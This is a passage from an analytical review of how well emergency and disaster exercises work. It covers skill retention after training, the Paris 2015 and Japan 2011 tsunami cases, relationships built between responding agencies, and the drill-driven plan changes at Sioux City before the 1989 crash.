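### From a cardiac arrest to a disaster

Cardiac arrests suit drills unusually well because experts largely agree on what to do. Guidelines for children, for example, call for compressions within 10 seconds of recognising the arrest and adrenaline within five minutes, so a facilitator with a stopwatch can tell a team straight away whether it was fast enough. Nobody could have scored the decision whether to send paramedics into the Manchester Arena foyer this way, because the right answer depended on where the danger was.

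Hospitals also get frequent feedback from real arrests. The Banner hospitals averaged about 127 a year each, so a hospital that taught its staff something harmful would have some chance of noticing, whereas a city that rehearses a bad plan for a bombing may not find out for decades. Skills fade within months. A nurse who learns to use a defibrillator may well need it in that time, but most people who attend a disaster exercise will never use what they learned in a disaster.

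Because disasters are rare, the first few disaster exercises could teach staff more than the same number of mock codes. A cardiac team that skips a drill still gets practice from its patients, but an exercise may be the only practice emergency staff ever get at receiving 40 casualties at once. This advantage depends on the real event being similar enough to the exercise for the lessons to apply.

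The evidence from cardiac arrests applies best to the parts of a disaster response that are also short, standard tasks, such as tying a tourniquet or resuscitating one patient. It applies much less well to choosing which patient gets the only free operating theatre, or to getting the police to call the fire service.

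## How long does familiarity last, and does it help when events depart from the script?

Emergency skills fade within months of a rehearsal, though short, frequent practice can slow this a lot. How much rehearsal helps in an unexpected event depends on what people rehearsed. In the 2011 tsunami in Japan, about 600 schoolchildren in one district survived by running to the refuge they had used in drills and then continuing past it. About 200 of their neighbours probably died after fleeing to a building where residents had held a tsunami drill eight days earlier.

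### What rehearsal changes under stress

Frightened people have less attention and find it harder to keep several things in mind. Rehearsal helps partly by making the situation easier to recognise. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about difficult decisions and found that they usually recognised a fire as a type they knew and did the first workable thing that came to mind, rather than comparing options. Similarly, a nurse who has rehearsed a mass-casualty incident may start clearing beds after the first two ambulance calls, while a colleague who hasn't waits for someone to confirm what has happened.

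Practice also leaves people with less to work out during an emergency. If the charge nurse at Marsh Lane, the invented hospital, already knows which patients to move first, she can think about the one who doesn't fit the routine. People who practise steps in a fixed order leave out fewer of them, because finishing one step reminds them of the next. Government of Japan (2020) quotes a survivor of the 2011 tsunami who recalled that, at the thought of running for the hills, "my body reacted, thanks to the routine emergency drills".

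All of this depends on recognising the situation correctly. Somebody who mistakes it for something familiar may do the wrong thing just as quickly.

### How quickly emergency skills fade

*Impact of structured basic life-support course on nurses' cardiopulmonary resuscitation knowledge* tested 57 nurses in a children's department before a CPR course, just after it and six months later.

| What the nurses did well | Before | Just after | Six months later |
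|---|---|---|---|
| CPR alone | 0% | 63% | 16% |
| Chest compressions with a second rescuer | 28% | 86% | 63% |
| Breaths with a bag and mask | 25% | 93% | 97% |
| Average mark in a knowledge test | 58% | 83% | 76% |

After six months the nurses had lost about three-quarters of their gain in one-rescuer CPR, but less than a third of their gain on the written knowledge test. They had lost none of their gain with the bag and mask, perhaps because they also used it at work. Someone who judged the nurses by the written test would have badly overestimated what they could do for a patient.

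Members of the public do not retain much more. In *Three-Month Retention of Basic Life Support with an Automated External Defibrillator*, only about 11 per cent of laypeople passed a practical test three months after training. They still did 13 or 14 of the 17 steps adequately on average, so many of those who failed might have been useful in a real emergency. *First aid skill retention of first responders within the workplace* found that many skills had deteriorated, some as early as 30 days after training, although the first aiders did not have to renew their certificates for two years.

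How quickly skills fade depends on the task. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, skills in defibrillation and emergency airway care decline four to six months after training. Keyhole surgery skills decline after six to eight months, and skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. The loss is often partial. Anaesthetists in one study kept 80 per cent of their airway skills, but trainee orthopaedic surgeons in another completely lost their ability to perform a simulated shoulder procedure after six months without practice.

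These intervals are short compared with the year or more that often separates disaster exercises. Many staff who had learned a physical skill only in an exercise would therefore do it badly in a real disaster. But they may remember where to report, or who is in charge, for longer than they remember how to do chest compressions. Written instructions also help, as the task card did for the Manchester responder who had practised two months earlier.

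### What refresher training achieves

Short, frequent sessions work better than occasional long ones. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of CPR retraining, describes a Canadian trial with 87 staff who treated children. One group practised at least once a month with equipment that gave immediate feedback, and 85 per cent of them kept to the schedule. The group's chest compressions improved within three months, and the improvement was still there after a year. After three months, staff with traditional training had not improved their compression depth and had become worse at letting the chest rise fully between compressions.

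Another trial in the review gave intensive care staff six half-hour sessions over six months. The sessions totaled only three hours but improved the staff's skills more than the standard course did.

*Effect of low-dose, high-frequency advanced life support training versus annual full-day training* compared the two schedules among 35 ambulance professionals. After a year, the frequent group scored 4.7 out of 5 in a simulated resuscitation, and the annual group scored 4.2. The gap was largest for non-technical skills such as teamwork and communication, at 4.8 against 3.9. This is encouraging for disaster planning because almost any emergency requires those skills. But the annual group had probably gone much longer without practice before the test, so the trial can't separate the effect of frequent practice from that of recent practice. A score of 4.2 is still respectable, which suggests that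 experienced professionals lose much less skill than newly trained nurses.

Hospitals can't hold a monthly rehearsal for the arrival of 40 casualties, but staff could practise parts of the response, such as opening the control room or finding the tourniquets, in ten minutes at the start of a shift. The trials give good reason to expect that this would maintain their ability to do those tasks. There is much less evidence that departments would then work well together.

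### Paris, 13 November 2015

At 10 am on Friday 13 November 2015, emergency medical teams in Paris rehearsed their response to shootings at several places in the city. At 9:20 that evening, suicide bombers struck outside the Stade de France, and gunmen then attacked cafés, restaurants and the Bataclan concert hall. The attacks killed 130 people. The gap between exercise and attack was less than half a day, compared with 54 days in Manchester, which was already unusually short.

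Hirsch, Carli and colleagues (2015), in *The medical response to multisite terrorist attacks in Paris*, report that some of the doctors who had been at the drill thought the real alert was another exercise. (The Los Angeles Times' *Doctors recount the Paris terror attacks* changed "some" to "many".) The mistake seems to have done little harm, since the ambulance service began sending teams within minutes of the first bombing. Such confusion is still a drawback of very recent practice, and a slower correction could have delayed treatment.

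Hirsch and colleagues, who worked for the city's public hospitals, call training "a key factor in the success of treatment". Those hospitals received 302 injured patients, of whom four died, two of them on arrival. Seventy-six needed surgery or a similar procedure immediately, so even if all four deaths were in that group, only about 5 per cent of the most urgent patients died. The health ministry counted seven hospital deaths among 643 injured people across the Paris region, a similar overall death rate of about 1 per cent.

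The ministry's account is more sombre about preparation. Philippe, Brahic and colleagues (2016), in *French Ministry of Health's response to Paris attacks of 13 November 2015*, mention the morning's drill and add that "nothing could prepare the medical teams for the violence observed that night". The two accounts are probably compatible, since two senior emergency doctors, Pierre Carli and Bruno Riou, signed both, and Hirsch and colleagues also write that no simulation had anticipated violence on such a scale. The drills had probably taught teams how to organise themselves, but not what it would be like to treat so many young people with gunshot wounds.

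It is hard to say how much the morning's drill added. The drill was for the ambulance service and the fire brigade, so it can't explain why the operating theatres did well. The Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital expanded from two emergency operating theatres to ten, partly because many staff came in without waiting for a call. A surgeon at another hospital credited "spontaneity and professionalism", and noted that staff and sterile equipment were free because it was a weekend night.

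The ambulance service had also spent two years developing treatment for gunshot wounds, held three field exercises on it, and responded to the Charlie Hebdo attack in January. This preparation plausibly strengthened the habit of holding teams back. Commanders divided 45 medical teams among the sites and kept 15 in reserve, despite the natural temptation to send everybody to the first scene. But the emergency plan included that rule, and the teams might well have followed it even if their last drill had been a month earlier.

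### How Kamaishi's schoolchildren survived the tsunami

The Paris attacks closely resembled the drill, but the tsunami of 11 March 2011 was much larger than planners in Kamaishi, a city on Japan's north-east coast, had expected. Two neighbouring schools there, Kamaishi East Junior High School and Unosumai Elementary School, stood close to the sea but outside the forecast flood area.

鳥谷部 (2018), in *東日本大震災における釜石の奇跡と悲劇*, reconstructs how schoolchildren in Kamaishi escaped the 2011 tsunami. The earthquake struck at 2:46 pm and a power cut silenced the loudspeakers, but members of the junior high's football club ran off shouting that a tsunami was coming, and other pupils followed. The younger children had gone up to the third floor of their own building. When their teachers saw the older pupils leaving, they sent the younger ones along the same route, which the schools had practised together.

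They all reached the designated refuge, a care home about a kilometre away. Pupils noticed that the cliff behind it was crumbling, and the group moved on to a second care home. When they saw the wave coming behind them, they ran another 500 metres uphill to a stonemason's yard. The water flooded the ground floor of the first care home and stopped at the foundations of the second. It also left a car lodged in the third floor of a school building, so the younger children might have died if they had stayed on the third floor of their school.

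The survival rate among Kamaishi's schoolchildren is a poor measure of what the drills achieved, because it covers all 14 of the city's schools. The tsunami overwhelmed only three of them, according to The Japan Times' *Students credit survival to disaster preparedness drills* (2011). Toshitaka Katada, a disaster researcher who had advised the schools since 2004, puts the rate at 99.8 per cent in Wedge (2011), with 2,926 children saved and five lost. *Disaster Management Education in Kamaishi*, from the Consulate-General of Japan in Atlanta, gives 2,911 survivors, which leaves the rate unchanged.

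The five children who died were absent or had already gone home. One girl went to help an elderly neighbour escape, as Katada had taught older pupils to do, and died when an aftershock toppled a chest of drawers onto her.

The roughly 600 pupils at the two Unosumai schools are a better test. Ishiwatari and Arakida report in *Evacuation* that about 20,000 (3.3 per cent) of the 602,000 people in the flooded areas died or went missing. At that rate, the two schools would have lost about 20 pupils. Their risk was probably higher, because the tsunami destroyed both buildings. But the pupils moved as a group and would mostly have lived or died together, so their survival is closer to one good outcome than to 600 separate ones.

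Reasonable evidence suggests that teaching mattered. When a tsunami warning came in 2006, fewer than 10 per cent of Kamaishi's pupils evacuated. The schools then taught disaster prevention for about ten hours a year, and in 2011 pupils ran without waiting for an order. *Mortality in the 2011 Tsunami in Japan* also found a pronounced dip in deaths among school-age children in Iwate, Kamaishi's prefecture, but not in the other prefectures it studied. Part of the reason may be that Iwate's steep coast puts high ground close to many schools. The tsunami also came on a weekday afternoon, when teachers could lead children to safety as a group.

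### Why most of Okawa's pupils died

At Okawa Elementary School in Ishinomaki, further south, 74 of the 108 pupils died or went missing, and ten staff died. According to the Japan Disasters Digital Archive's *大川小津波訴訟、遺族側の勝訴が変える学校安全*, 103 pupils had been at school that day. Seventy-two of the 74 were in the school's care.

Ishiwatari and Arakida write that teachers led the pupils from the building to the playground, "as they had been trained to do". That was sensible after an earthquake, but none of the school's manuals clearly named a refuge from a tsunami, as Yoshioka, Saito and colleagues explain in *What Can We Learn from the Okawa Elementary School Tsunami Litigation?*, a discussion with the families' lawyers. The teachers kept the children in the playground for about 50 minutes, then set off towards higher ground near the river, where the wave caught them.

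Okawa had more warning time than Kamaishi. The wave arrived 51 minutes after the earthquake, while witnesses in Unosumai saw water coming over the sea wall after about 30 minutes. High ground was also closer. A district court found that a hill was two minutes' walk from the school (Japan Disasters Digital Archive), while Kamaishi's pupils had to run more than a kilometre. Time and distance alone can't explain the difference, though the hill may have looked dangerous to teachers with small children during the aftershocks.

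Chance played a larger part. Some of Kamaishi's footballers were ready to run at once, and the crumbling cliff gave everyone a visible reason to leave the first refuge. If the cliff had held, they might have stayed. They might still have survived, as all the care home's residents did after staff moved them to the third floor, but there may not have been room for 600 children as well.

The pupils' ages matter too, because Okawa had no teenagers to lead the way. About 200 residents died in the surrounding area, so the teachers were not the only ones who misjudged the danger.

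Even so, preparation probably explains much of the difference. Kamaishi's pupils had practised going to a particular place and had learned not to assume it was safe, while Okawa's had practised only the first step. The Japan Times (2019) reports that Japan's Supreme Court upheld damages of about ¥1.44 billion for the families of 23 Okawa pupils, on the grounds that an updated contingency plan could have prevented the deaths. But these are two extreme cases that became famous because of their outcomes, and a fairer comparison would include the many coastal schools that escaped without attracting attention.

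### Should people practise one scenario or many?

Transfer is psychologists' term for applying what was learned in one situation to a different one. There is experimental evidence that varied practice improves it. In 1978, Robert Kerr and Bernard Booth had eight-year-olds throw beanbags at a target. One group practised only from three feet, and another practised from two and four feet. When both groups threw from three feet, the second group was more accurate, even though only the first had practised at that distance. The usual explanation is that varied practice teaches people to adjust an action as well as repeat it.

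A 2005 basketball experiment by Katherine Keetch, Richard Schmidt and colleagues supports repetition. Experienced players took shots from several distances and generally scored less often from further away. But they had practised far more from the free-throw line than from anywhere else, and that repetition gave them an advantage at that one distance, where they did better than the trend across the other distances predicted.

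Both experiments tested simple movements in calm conditions, so they are only a rough guide to disasters. They suggest that staff should repeat tasks that hardly change, such as chest compressions, while varying details that differ between emergencies, such as where the casualties come from and which managers are missing.

In the 1980s, the Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki made a related distinction between routine and adaptive expertise. Routine experts carry out a familiar procedure quickly and accurately. Adaptive experts also understand why it works, so they can adapt it when conditions change.

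Kamaishi's pupils needed both a routine and an understanding of its purpose. The routine got them to the first refuge quickly, and they went further because they knew the point was to get above the water. Katada had taught them three rules: don't trust assumptions about how far the water will come, do the best you can, and be the first to evacuate. *The School Education to Improve the Disaster Response Capacity* (Katada and Kanai, 2016) contrasts this "attitude-oriented" teaching with lessons that frighten children or only give them facts. Katada has an obvious interest in crediting his own programme, but the pupils' behaviour matches his rules closely.

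The pupils did not have to adapt very much, though. The event was still a tsunami and the right response was still to run uphill, so going on to a second refuge was a bit like throwing the beanbag from a new distance. Kamaishi is much weaker evidence that practice helps when the rehearsed action is wrong.

### When people rehearse the wrong response

A serious objection to exercises is that they may give people false confidence, or train them in a response that doesn't suit the real event. Abraham Luchins demonstrated the second problem in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water with three jars. People who had solved several puzzles with the same long method tended to keep using it on later puzzles that had a much shorter solution. When the long method didn't work, some failed to solve a puzzle that people who had not practised found easy.

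The most disturbing real example is the Unosumai Disaster Prevention Center, a two-storey building that the city opened in February 2010 in the same district as Kamaishi's two schools. Despite its name, it was not a designated refuge from tsunamis. The official refuges were outdoors and residents complained of the cold during drills, so local organisers who wanted higher attendance got the city's permission to hold them in the building instead. Kamaishi City's official inquiry report, *釜石市鵜住居地区防災センターにおける東日本大震災津波被災調査報告書* (2014), records that 101 people took part in a tsunami drill there on 3 March 2011. Eight days later an estimated 241 people fled to the building, and 34 survived. The city's earlier estimate was 163 people, including the same 34 survivors.

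Several survivors told investigators that they went to the building because the drills had used it. One local official had seen these as drills for the sake of drilling and expected people to go to the proper refuges in a real tsunami, but many residents did not know that.

The drills were one cause among several. After an earthquake in Chile in February 2010, 34 people took refuge in the building, although nobody had yet held a drill there. The flood map showed the site as safe, and the first official warning in 2011 predicted a wave of only three metres, less than half the height of the sea wall. Some people also knew where the official refuge was but followed their neighbours. The inquiry nevertheless concluded that repeated drills had spread the belief that the building was a refuge, and the survivors' testimony makes this convincing. The last drill was recent enough to be fresh in people's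 minds, which would have made matters worse.

Real experience can also cause false confidence, so cancelling exercises would not prevent it. In interviews for the Cabinet Office of Japan's *東日本大震災時の地震・津波避難に関する集落ヒアリング調査* (2012), residents described people who died in the 2011 tsunami because the one in 1960 had convinced them that the water would never come so far. Rehearsing the official plan is not enough either. In a survey that Ishiwatari and Arakida report, about 40 per cent of evacuees went to designated shelters, and the 2011 tsunami flooded the shelters of roughly 30 per cent of those people.

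A better remedy is to practise noticing that the plan has failed. Luchins found that telling people not to be blind helped some of them see the shorter solution, and Katada's first rule is a similar warning. *Development and Social Implementation of Smartphone App Nige-Tore* (Yamori and Sugiyama, 2020) describes an evacuation-drill app that lets people compare their progress with a simulated tsunami, so they can find out that a familiar route is too slow. Organisers of ordinary drills can do something similar at almost no cost by closing the usual refuge halfway through and watching where people go.

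## Do exercises build relationships that matter in a crisis?

Responders who already know each other tend to communicate better in a real emergency. It is less clear that exercises build these relationships, because agencies also meet through ordinary work, and some joint exercises involve little collaboration.

### What a relationship could change

The claim is that people who have rehearsed together share information sooner, know what the other organisation can do, and accept its staff's judgement. Suppose a fire officer at the train derailment near Marsh Lane, the invented hospital, sees a tank wagon leaking something he can't identify. If he has met the charge nurse at a joint exercise, he may ring her at once, because he remembers that she needs 20 minutes to set up decontamination showers and prefers a false alarm to a late warning. If he has never met her, he will probably wait until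 he knows what the chemical is and then pass a message through his control room.

*Knowing what a partner can do* matters because people don't ask for help they don't know exists. *Lessons Learned from the 2019 Nebraska Floods* quotes someone from a state anti-hunger organisation that worked with a large national organisation in the town of Fremont. After a couple of months, the national organisation said it hadn't known it could ask for the help it was getting. The state organisation also had ice, refrigerated trailers, qualified lorry drivers and volunteer coordinators to offer. An afternoon's tabletop exercise could have revealed this, but a one-page list could have done the same.

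Accepting a partner's judgement saves the time it would take to check it. If a fire officer reports that a train carriage is stable, an ambulance commander who has seen him work may send paramedics in immediately. A commander who doesn't know him may want a second opinion, which could take ten minutes. The drawback of accepting his judgement is that he could be wrong.

### Who knew whom before the fire

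The most useful evidence comes from wildfires, which are fairly common and bring together agencies whose staff may never have met. Researchers ask responders whom they knew beforehand and whom they dealt with during the fire, then map the answers as a network.

Nowell and Steelman (2015), in *Communication under Fire*, studied three large American wildfires this way. They recorded how well pairs of responders had known each other before the fire, and whether the two had similar roles or affiliations. People who had known each other communicated more often and with fewer problems, and familiarity mattered more than having a similar role. Communication was worst between strangers with similar roles. The Northwest Fire Science Consortium's summary of the study, *Communication Under Fire* (2016), suggests that people in similar jobs assume too much about what the other person knows or intends.

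The responders rated the communication themselves, and people may forgive a misunderstanding with someone they like. But that can't explain why strangers with similar roles got worse ratings than other strangers, so the ratings probably reflect real problems too.

*Choose your collaborators wisely* (2022), a study of wildfire responses in Canada and Sweden, found that responders were more effective when they collaborated with others working on the same task, or when one responder handled two tasks that depended on each other. Responders with more collaborators were no more effective. An exercise that introduces an evacuation planner to 30 people may therefore be worth less than one in which she works with the police officer who will close the roads.

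Surveys of managers after two very large fires show how many of their working relationships were new.

| | Västmanland, Sweden (2014) | Fort McMurray, Canada (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships per person before the fire | 6.9 | 13.7 |
| Relationships per person in use during the fire | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Share of those in use that were new | 46% | 18% |
| Share of earlier relationships not used | 46% | 43% |

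The Canadians started with twice as many relationships but used only 2.6 more each, perhaps because nobody can work closely with 14 people at once. They also rated their collaboration as more effective, but their clearer command structure could equally explain that. The share of unused relationships is probably too high, because the surveys counted any earlier collaboration as a relationship but counted it as used only if the two people collaborated a lot during the fire.

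Strangers sometimes cooperate very well. During the 2011 attack on the Norwegian island of Utøya, a local man and his girlfriend took four police officers they had never met aboard their boat. The man chose the landing site and got them there at 45 knots. But everybody could see what needed doing, and he had a fast boat. Knowing each other beforehand probably matters more when the request is unclear or the people being asked have reasons to refuse.

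People are also poor at predicting whom they will rely on, according to *Patterns of preference and practice* (Faas, Velez and colleagues, 2017). Before the 2013 fire season, the researchers asked local leaders in the north-western United States whom they would trust as a liaison with an incident management team, the outside specialists who coordinate the response to a large fire. After 21 fires, the researchers asked who had helped local agencies work with these teams. The comparison covers 159 respondents from 19 counties.

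Before the fires, 40 per cent of the nominations went to the fire service and 13 per cent to federal land agencies such as the Forest Service. During the fires, federal land agencies received 34 per cent, and no other type of local agency reached 10 per cent. The share of respondents who named somebody from their own type of agency fell from 45 per cent to 3 per cent.

The change in wording probably accounts for part of that fall. The first question was about explaining the community to the team, while the second was about explaining the team to local agencies, and a federal employee is a more natural answer to the second. Jurisdiction also matters, because these fires often start in national forests and the Forest Service gets involved first. Even so, an organiser who invites only people local agencies already trust could easily leave out others those agencies will need.

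### Do exercises create these relationships?

None of these network studies establishes whether the responders had met at an exercise, on an earlier fire or outside work. A researcher could find out fairly easily by adding that question to the survey.

Boston's agencies had so many kinds of contact that it is just as hard to tell which ones built their relationships. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts describes relationships as a by-product of both marathon planning and exercises. *What Have We Learned since September 11, 2001?* (Hu, Knox and Kapucu, 2014) compares the network in Boston's formal emergency plan with the one that responded to the bombing, as reconstructed from news articles and official reports. It credits long-term planning, frequent contact through plans, training and exercises, and an integrated communication system, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

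Ordinary work probably creates more relationships than exercises do, because there is more of it. If a police officer and a firefighter meet at one road accident a week for half an hour, they spend 26 hours a year together, which is more time than they would spend in three full-day exercises. Informal contact may also help. A Canadian official involved in the Fort McMurray response said that having had a coffee with someone, or even knowing them by reputation, made a real difference in an emergency.

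Exercises should therefore contribute most to relationships between organisations that rarely meet otherwise, such as a hospital and a fire control room. But organisers have to invite them, and the fire service in Greater Manchester repeatedly left fire control out.

Before-and-after comparisons come closest to isolating the effect of exercises. *Collaboration Exercises in Emergency Work*, by Carlström, Berlin and colleagues, describes a 2004 study by Ronald Perry that made such a comparison. Before the services exercised together, police officers had little confidence in how the fire departments organised themselves, and ambulance staff had only a vague idea of how the police were managed. The officers' confidence and the ambulance staff's understanding both improved after the exercises. This is reasonable evidence that exercises can teach people about other services, but it doesn't show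 that they worked together better in a later emergency.

### Exercising side by side

People can attend the same exercise without working together. *The 90-Second Collaboration* (Berlin and Carlström, 2008) followed police, fire and ambulance crews through four joint exercises, from the arrival of the first units to the end. The services collaborated relatively little, and when they did, it was mostly because one of them was short of staff. Otherwise they preferred to repeat what they already knew how to do.

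That result suggests that exercises could easily be improved by leaving one service short-handed on purpose. Swedish researchers later developed the three-level collaboration exercise, which includes problems that require the services to take over parts of each other's work. Participants try different ways of solving them and discuss the results in a seminar.

Carlström and colleagues combined surveys of 477 participants in Norwegian and Swedish exercises, including 131 from the three-level format. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave an average of 3.54 for how much they had learned and 3.64 for how useful the exercise would be in real work. Participants in the three-level exercises gave averages of 3.78 for learning and 3.72 for usefulness. Their usefulness rating was only 0.08 points higher, so the three-level format hardly changed how useful participants expected the exercise to be.

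Most respondents also said that the exercises affected their everyday work, which is the closest these studies come to measuring a change in later practice. But the researchers did not check whether, for example, participants called each other more often six months later. Response rates ranged from 17 to 95 per cent, and where the rate was lowest, the people who answered may have been unusually enthusiastic. *The impact of the three-level collaboration exercise on collaboration and leadership*, which used the format for hospital evacuations, reports that participants understood collaboration better afterwards but leaves the long-term effect to future research.

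Respondents in the Nordic surveys also considered the exercises more valuable for commanders than for field staff. This is a problem if the relationships that matter are between the people who arrive first.

### Turnover and the duty roster

Staff turnover damages relationships faster than individual skill, because a relationship depends on two people staying in their jobs. If 15 per cent of the staff in each of two agencies leave every year, 61 per cent of the people who attended an exercise will still be there after three years. The chance that both members of a pair from different agencies will still be there is 38 per cent (0.85⁶).

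The people who met at the exercise must also be on duty at the same time. Suppose two agencies each have 12 officers who take turns on call, and three from each attend the exercise. If the rosters are independent, the chance that both officers on call during a crisis attended is 1/4 × 1/4, or about 6 per cent. After three years of staff turnover, it is about 2 per cent, unless the agencies have held another exercise.

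These figures are too pessimistic in some ways. An officer who moves to a neighbouring force keeps her contacts, and the person on duty can ask a colleague who to ring. In both the Swedish and the Canadian fires, two people were more likely to revive an old working relationship if they shared a collaborator, so a few well-connected staff may help many others.

Planners who meet regularly may be absent when an emergency comes. Before the Västmanland fire, the county's collaboration forum met four times a year. A local official recalled that the group did not assemble during the fire, and that people worked with strangers from other parts of the county. Inviting duty officers instead of their planning colleagues would solve part of this problem, but someone would have to cover their shifts.

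### When trust goes too far

Trust speeds up a response partly by making people check less. The Conversation's *Joining forces* quotes an emergency manager in Alberta who said that response happens at the "speed of trust", which the article explains as having no option to second-guess decisions. That is fine if the decisions are good, but an ambulance commander who trusts the fire officer completely may not mention that the carriage has just moved.

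Faas and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people in emergencies tend to act on messages from familiar sources, even though those sources are not always the most useful. None of the studies above measured whether responders who knew each other were slower to catch each other's mistakes, so they can't show how often this happens. An exercise could test this by having a trusted participant give a wrong instruction and seeing whether anyone objects.

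### Can formal arrangements replace personal ties?

Shared radio channels, liaison posts and agreed authority have the advantage of not depending on who is on duty. But a channel is useful only if responders know about it, and some in Boston did not. Good relationships are also not much help when responders can't reach each other. In *Relational Risk Assessment and Management*, Nowell, Steelman and McCaffrey found that one in four of 134 Forest Service districts had no plan for managing communication between agencies during a fire, and nearly half had no plan for keeping in touch if the power and phones failed.

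The evidence for liaison posts is more encouraging. Faas and colleagues found that 34 per cent of the nominations for people who had helped during the fires went directly to members of the outside teams, which have assigned roles for dealing with local agencies. Outsiders with a clear job can evidently make many of the necessary connections. They have more difficulty supplying local knowledge, and local agencies told Nowell and colleagues that they wanted the teams to be more sensitive to local conditions and to make contact earlier. Written information can help, but about one in five districts had no briefing packet ready for an incoming team.

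Agreed authority also seems to help. Across the 21 fires, responders gave their highest ratings to firefighting, dealings between agencies and public information, and their lowest to sharing costs, evacuation and shelter. Nowell and colleagues note that performance was generally better where the teams had formal control. But the teams also specialize in fighting fires, not running shelters, so expertise could explain much of the pattern.

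*Choose your collaborators wisely* gives another reason to settle authority in advance. When the chain of command was unclear, collaboration made responders more effective only if several of them worked together across several connected tasks, which is hard to organise during a fire. But formal agreements take time to draw up and, according to slides from North Carolina State University's *Social resilience* (2018), "you can't get into unified command with EVERYBODY". Organisations that nobody expected to need will have to rely on personal contacts or make new ones during the emergency.

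Agreeing on a procedure may also leave the hardest disagreement, over which aim comes first, unresolved. Another article in The Conversation describes a simulated terrorist attack, run before the Manchester bombing, in which 13 teams of commanders from different services had to decide whether to send non-specialist responders into a dangerous area to treat casualties. Only four teams sent them in. The commanders all believed they shared the goal of saving lives, but the police wanted to stop the attacker, the paramedics wanted to treat the injured, and the fire service wanted safe procedures in place first. Knowing each other better might have made them more polite without resolving the disagreement. A tabletop exercise is a good place to argue this out, as long as somebody then writes into the plan which aim comes first and who decides.

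## Do exercises produce better plans, or only longer lists of lessons?

Exercises can produce better plans as well as longer lists of lessons. After a drill at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1987, planners changed arrangements that responders then used in a real plane crash. But many faults found in exercises never lead to changes in the plan, and there are few good figures on how many of these faults organisations correct.

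### From a fault to a better plan

Suppose the water hose for the decontamination tent at Marsh Lane, the invented hospital, doesn't fit the tap. An exercise will help only if six things happen. The fault has to appear, somebody has to record it, and a particular person has to become responsible for it. That person needs money for a new hose, or permission from whoever runs the building. Someone then has to fit the hose, and staff have to try the tent again, because the new hose may leak.

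Staff won't find a fault like this if they just announce that they would now turn the water on. Ledbury and colleagues list this among the lessons from their 22 papers. People who only pretend to fetch a key or start the water may not find out until a real emergency that they don't know how.

The table starts with 100 faults in a plan and shows how many are left after each step if every step succeeds 80 or 90 per cent of the time.

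| Step | 80% succeed | 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The fault appears in the exercise | 80 | 90 |
| Somebody records it | 64 | 81 |
| Someone becomes responsible for it | 51 | 73 |
| That person gets the money or authority | 41 | 66 |
| Someone makes the change | 33 | 59 |
| A retest shows that the change works | 26 | 53 |

An organisation that manages 80 per cent at every step ends up with only 26 corrections that it knows to work, though it doesn't look badly run. If it held a second exercise before acting on the first, with an independent 80 per cent chance of revealing each fault, the two exercises would reveal 96 faults instead of 80, but the number of proven corrections would rise only from 26 to 31. Raising the four middle steps from 80 to 90 per cent would bring that number to 42 without a second exercise.

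The calculation is too optimistic because it treats all faults alike. A missing armband will get through every step, while a fault that needs a new building or another organisation's consent will probably stall at the fourth. The corrected faults may therefore be mostly the ones that are easy to fix, and counting them may overstate how much the plan improves.

### What Sioux City changed after its 1987 drill

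On 19 July 1989 the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart over Iowa. The debris disabled all three of the plane's hydraulic systems, so the pilots could steer only by varying the power of the other two engines. They reached Sioux Gateway Airport 44 minutes later, but the plane broke up and caught fire as it hit the runway. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived, 111 died that day or soon after, and one died about a month later.

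Sioux City's airport had rehearsed a very similar crash on 10 October 1987. The plane's captain explains in a talk, *The Crash of United Flight 232* (Haynes, 1991), that the drill simulated a wide-body aircraft crashing on the same closed runway, with 150 survivors. It showed that the plan involved too few of the surrounding communities. The airport was not meant for aircraft of that size and lacked the emergency services to handle one, so it would need its neighbours' ambulances and fire engines.

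Gary Brown, the local director of emergency services, was not satisfied with the drill and revised the plan, according to Haynes (1991). He brought more communities into the mutual aid programme, under which communities help one another in emergencies, and their representatives joined the planning meetings. He also added a team to treat psychological trauma. The planners had also found that ambulance crews took too long to get ready, so they changed where the ambulances waited.

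The city then had chances to try out the changes. A report in the Los Angeles Times (1989) mentions a decade of twice-yearly disaster drills, including one earlier that year about a jet crashing in a cornfield. The last drill took place on 16 June, 33 days before the crash. (The Los Angeles Times' *Sioux City Had Its Emergency Rescue Teams at Ready*, published just after the crash, put it only two weeks before.)

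The neighbours did come, and about 35 fire engines, ambulances and other vehicles were waiting when the plane arrived, some from 30 miles away. In all, 34 ambulances from more than 28 agencies responded, along with nine helicopters. Hildreth (1989), in *Disaster Planning Pays Off at Sioux City Air Crash*, reports that rescuers found, treated and took all of the roughly 40 critically injured victims to hospital within 45 minutes. Hildreth credits the annual drills and the planning for traffic control and security.

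### Whose lives could the changes have saved?

Extra ambulances could not have helped most of the people on board. Of the 111 who died, 76 died of impact injuries and 35 died from breathing smoke, who would have needed a quicker way out or a smaller fire. Of the other 185 people, 138 had minor injuries or none. At most, the remaining 47, who had serious injuries, could have depended on faster transport to survive.

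The true number is probably much lower, because many serious injuries don't kill within an hour or two. The plane's cockpit had collapsed to about waist height, and Haynes recalls that rescuers ignored it for around 35 minutes because they thought nobody inside could be alive. All four men in the cockpit survived, including one with two broken hips and eight broken ribs.

The neighbouring communities would probably have sent help even without the changes. Haynes writes that on the day nobody cared whether a community had a mutual aid agreement. Dispatchers called for help, and crews set off. Including those communities in the planning probably did make their crews faster and easier to direct.

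Sioux City was also lucky in much the same ways as Boston. Both hospitals were changing shifts, and 285 members of the Air National Guard were at the airport on their one duty day that month. Twenty-six minutes before the landing, the control tower declared the highest level of alert, normally reserved for a plane that had already crashed. Quentin Durward, a neurosurgeon who treated the victims, told Strauss in *What we learned from… Flight 232* that this warning "made all the difference". Federal investigators credited the emergency plan, the 1987 drill and the warning together.

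Haynes is generous with credit and has no programme to defend, but he was in the air when most of this happened and learned about the planning afterwards. His account is good evidence that a drill exposed a real gap and that a planner then filled it, but the evidence that filling it saved lives is much weaker.

Another fault at Sioux City had been found elsewhere before the crash but not corrected. About ten minutes after the crash, the two main fire trucks had run out of water. A third vehicle was supposed to refill them, but a small part inside its hose had turned sideways and blocked the flow. For about ten minutes nobody sprayed the fuselage, and the fire spread into the cabin. Staff at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida had found the same defect in the same type of vehicle five months earlier, but the Air Force did not act on it immediately.

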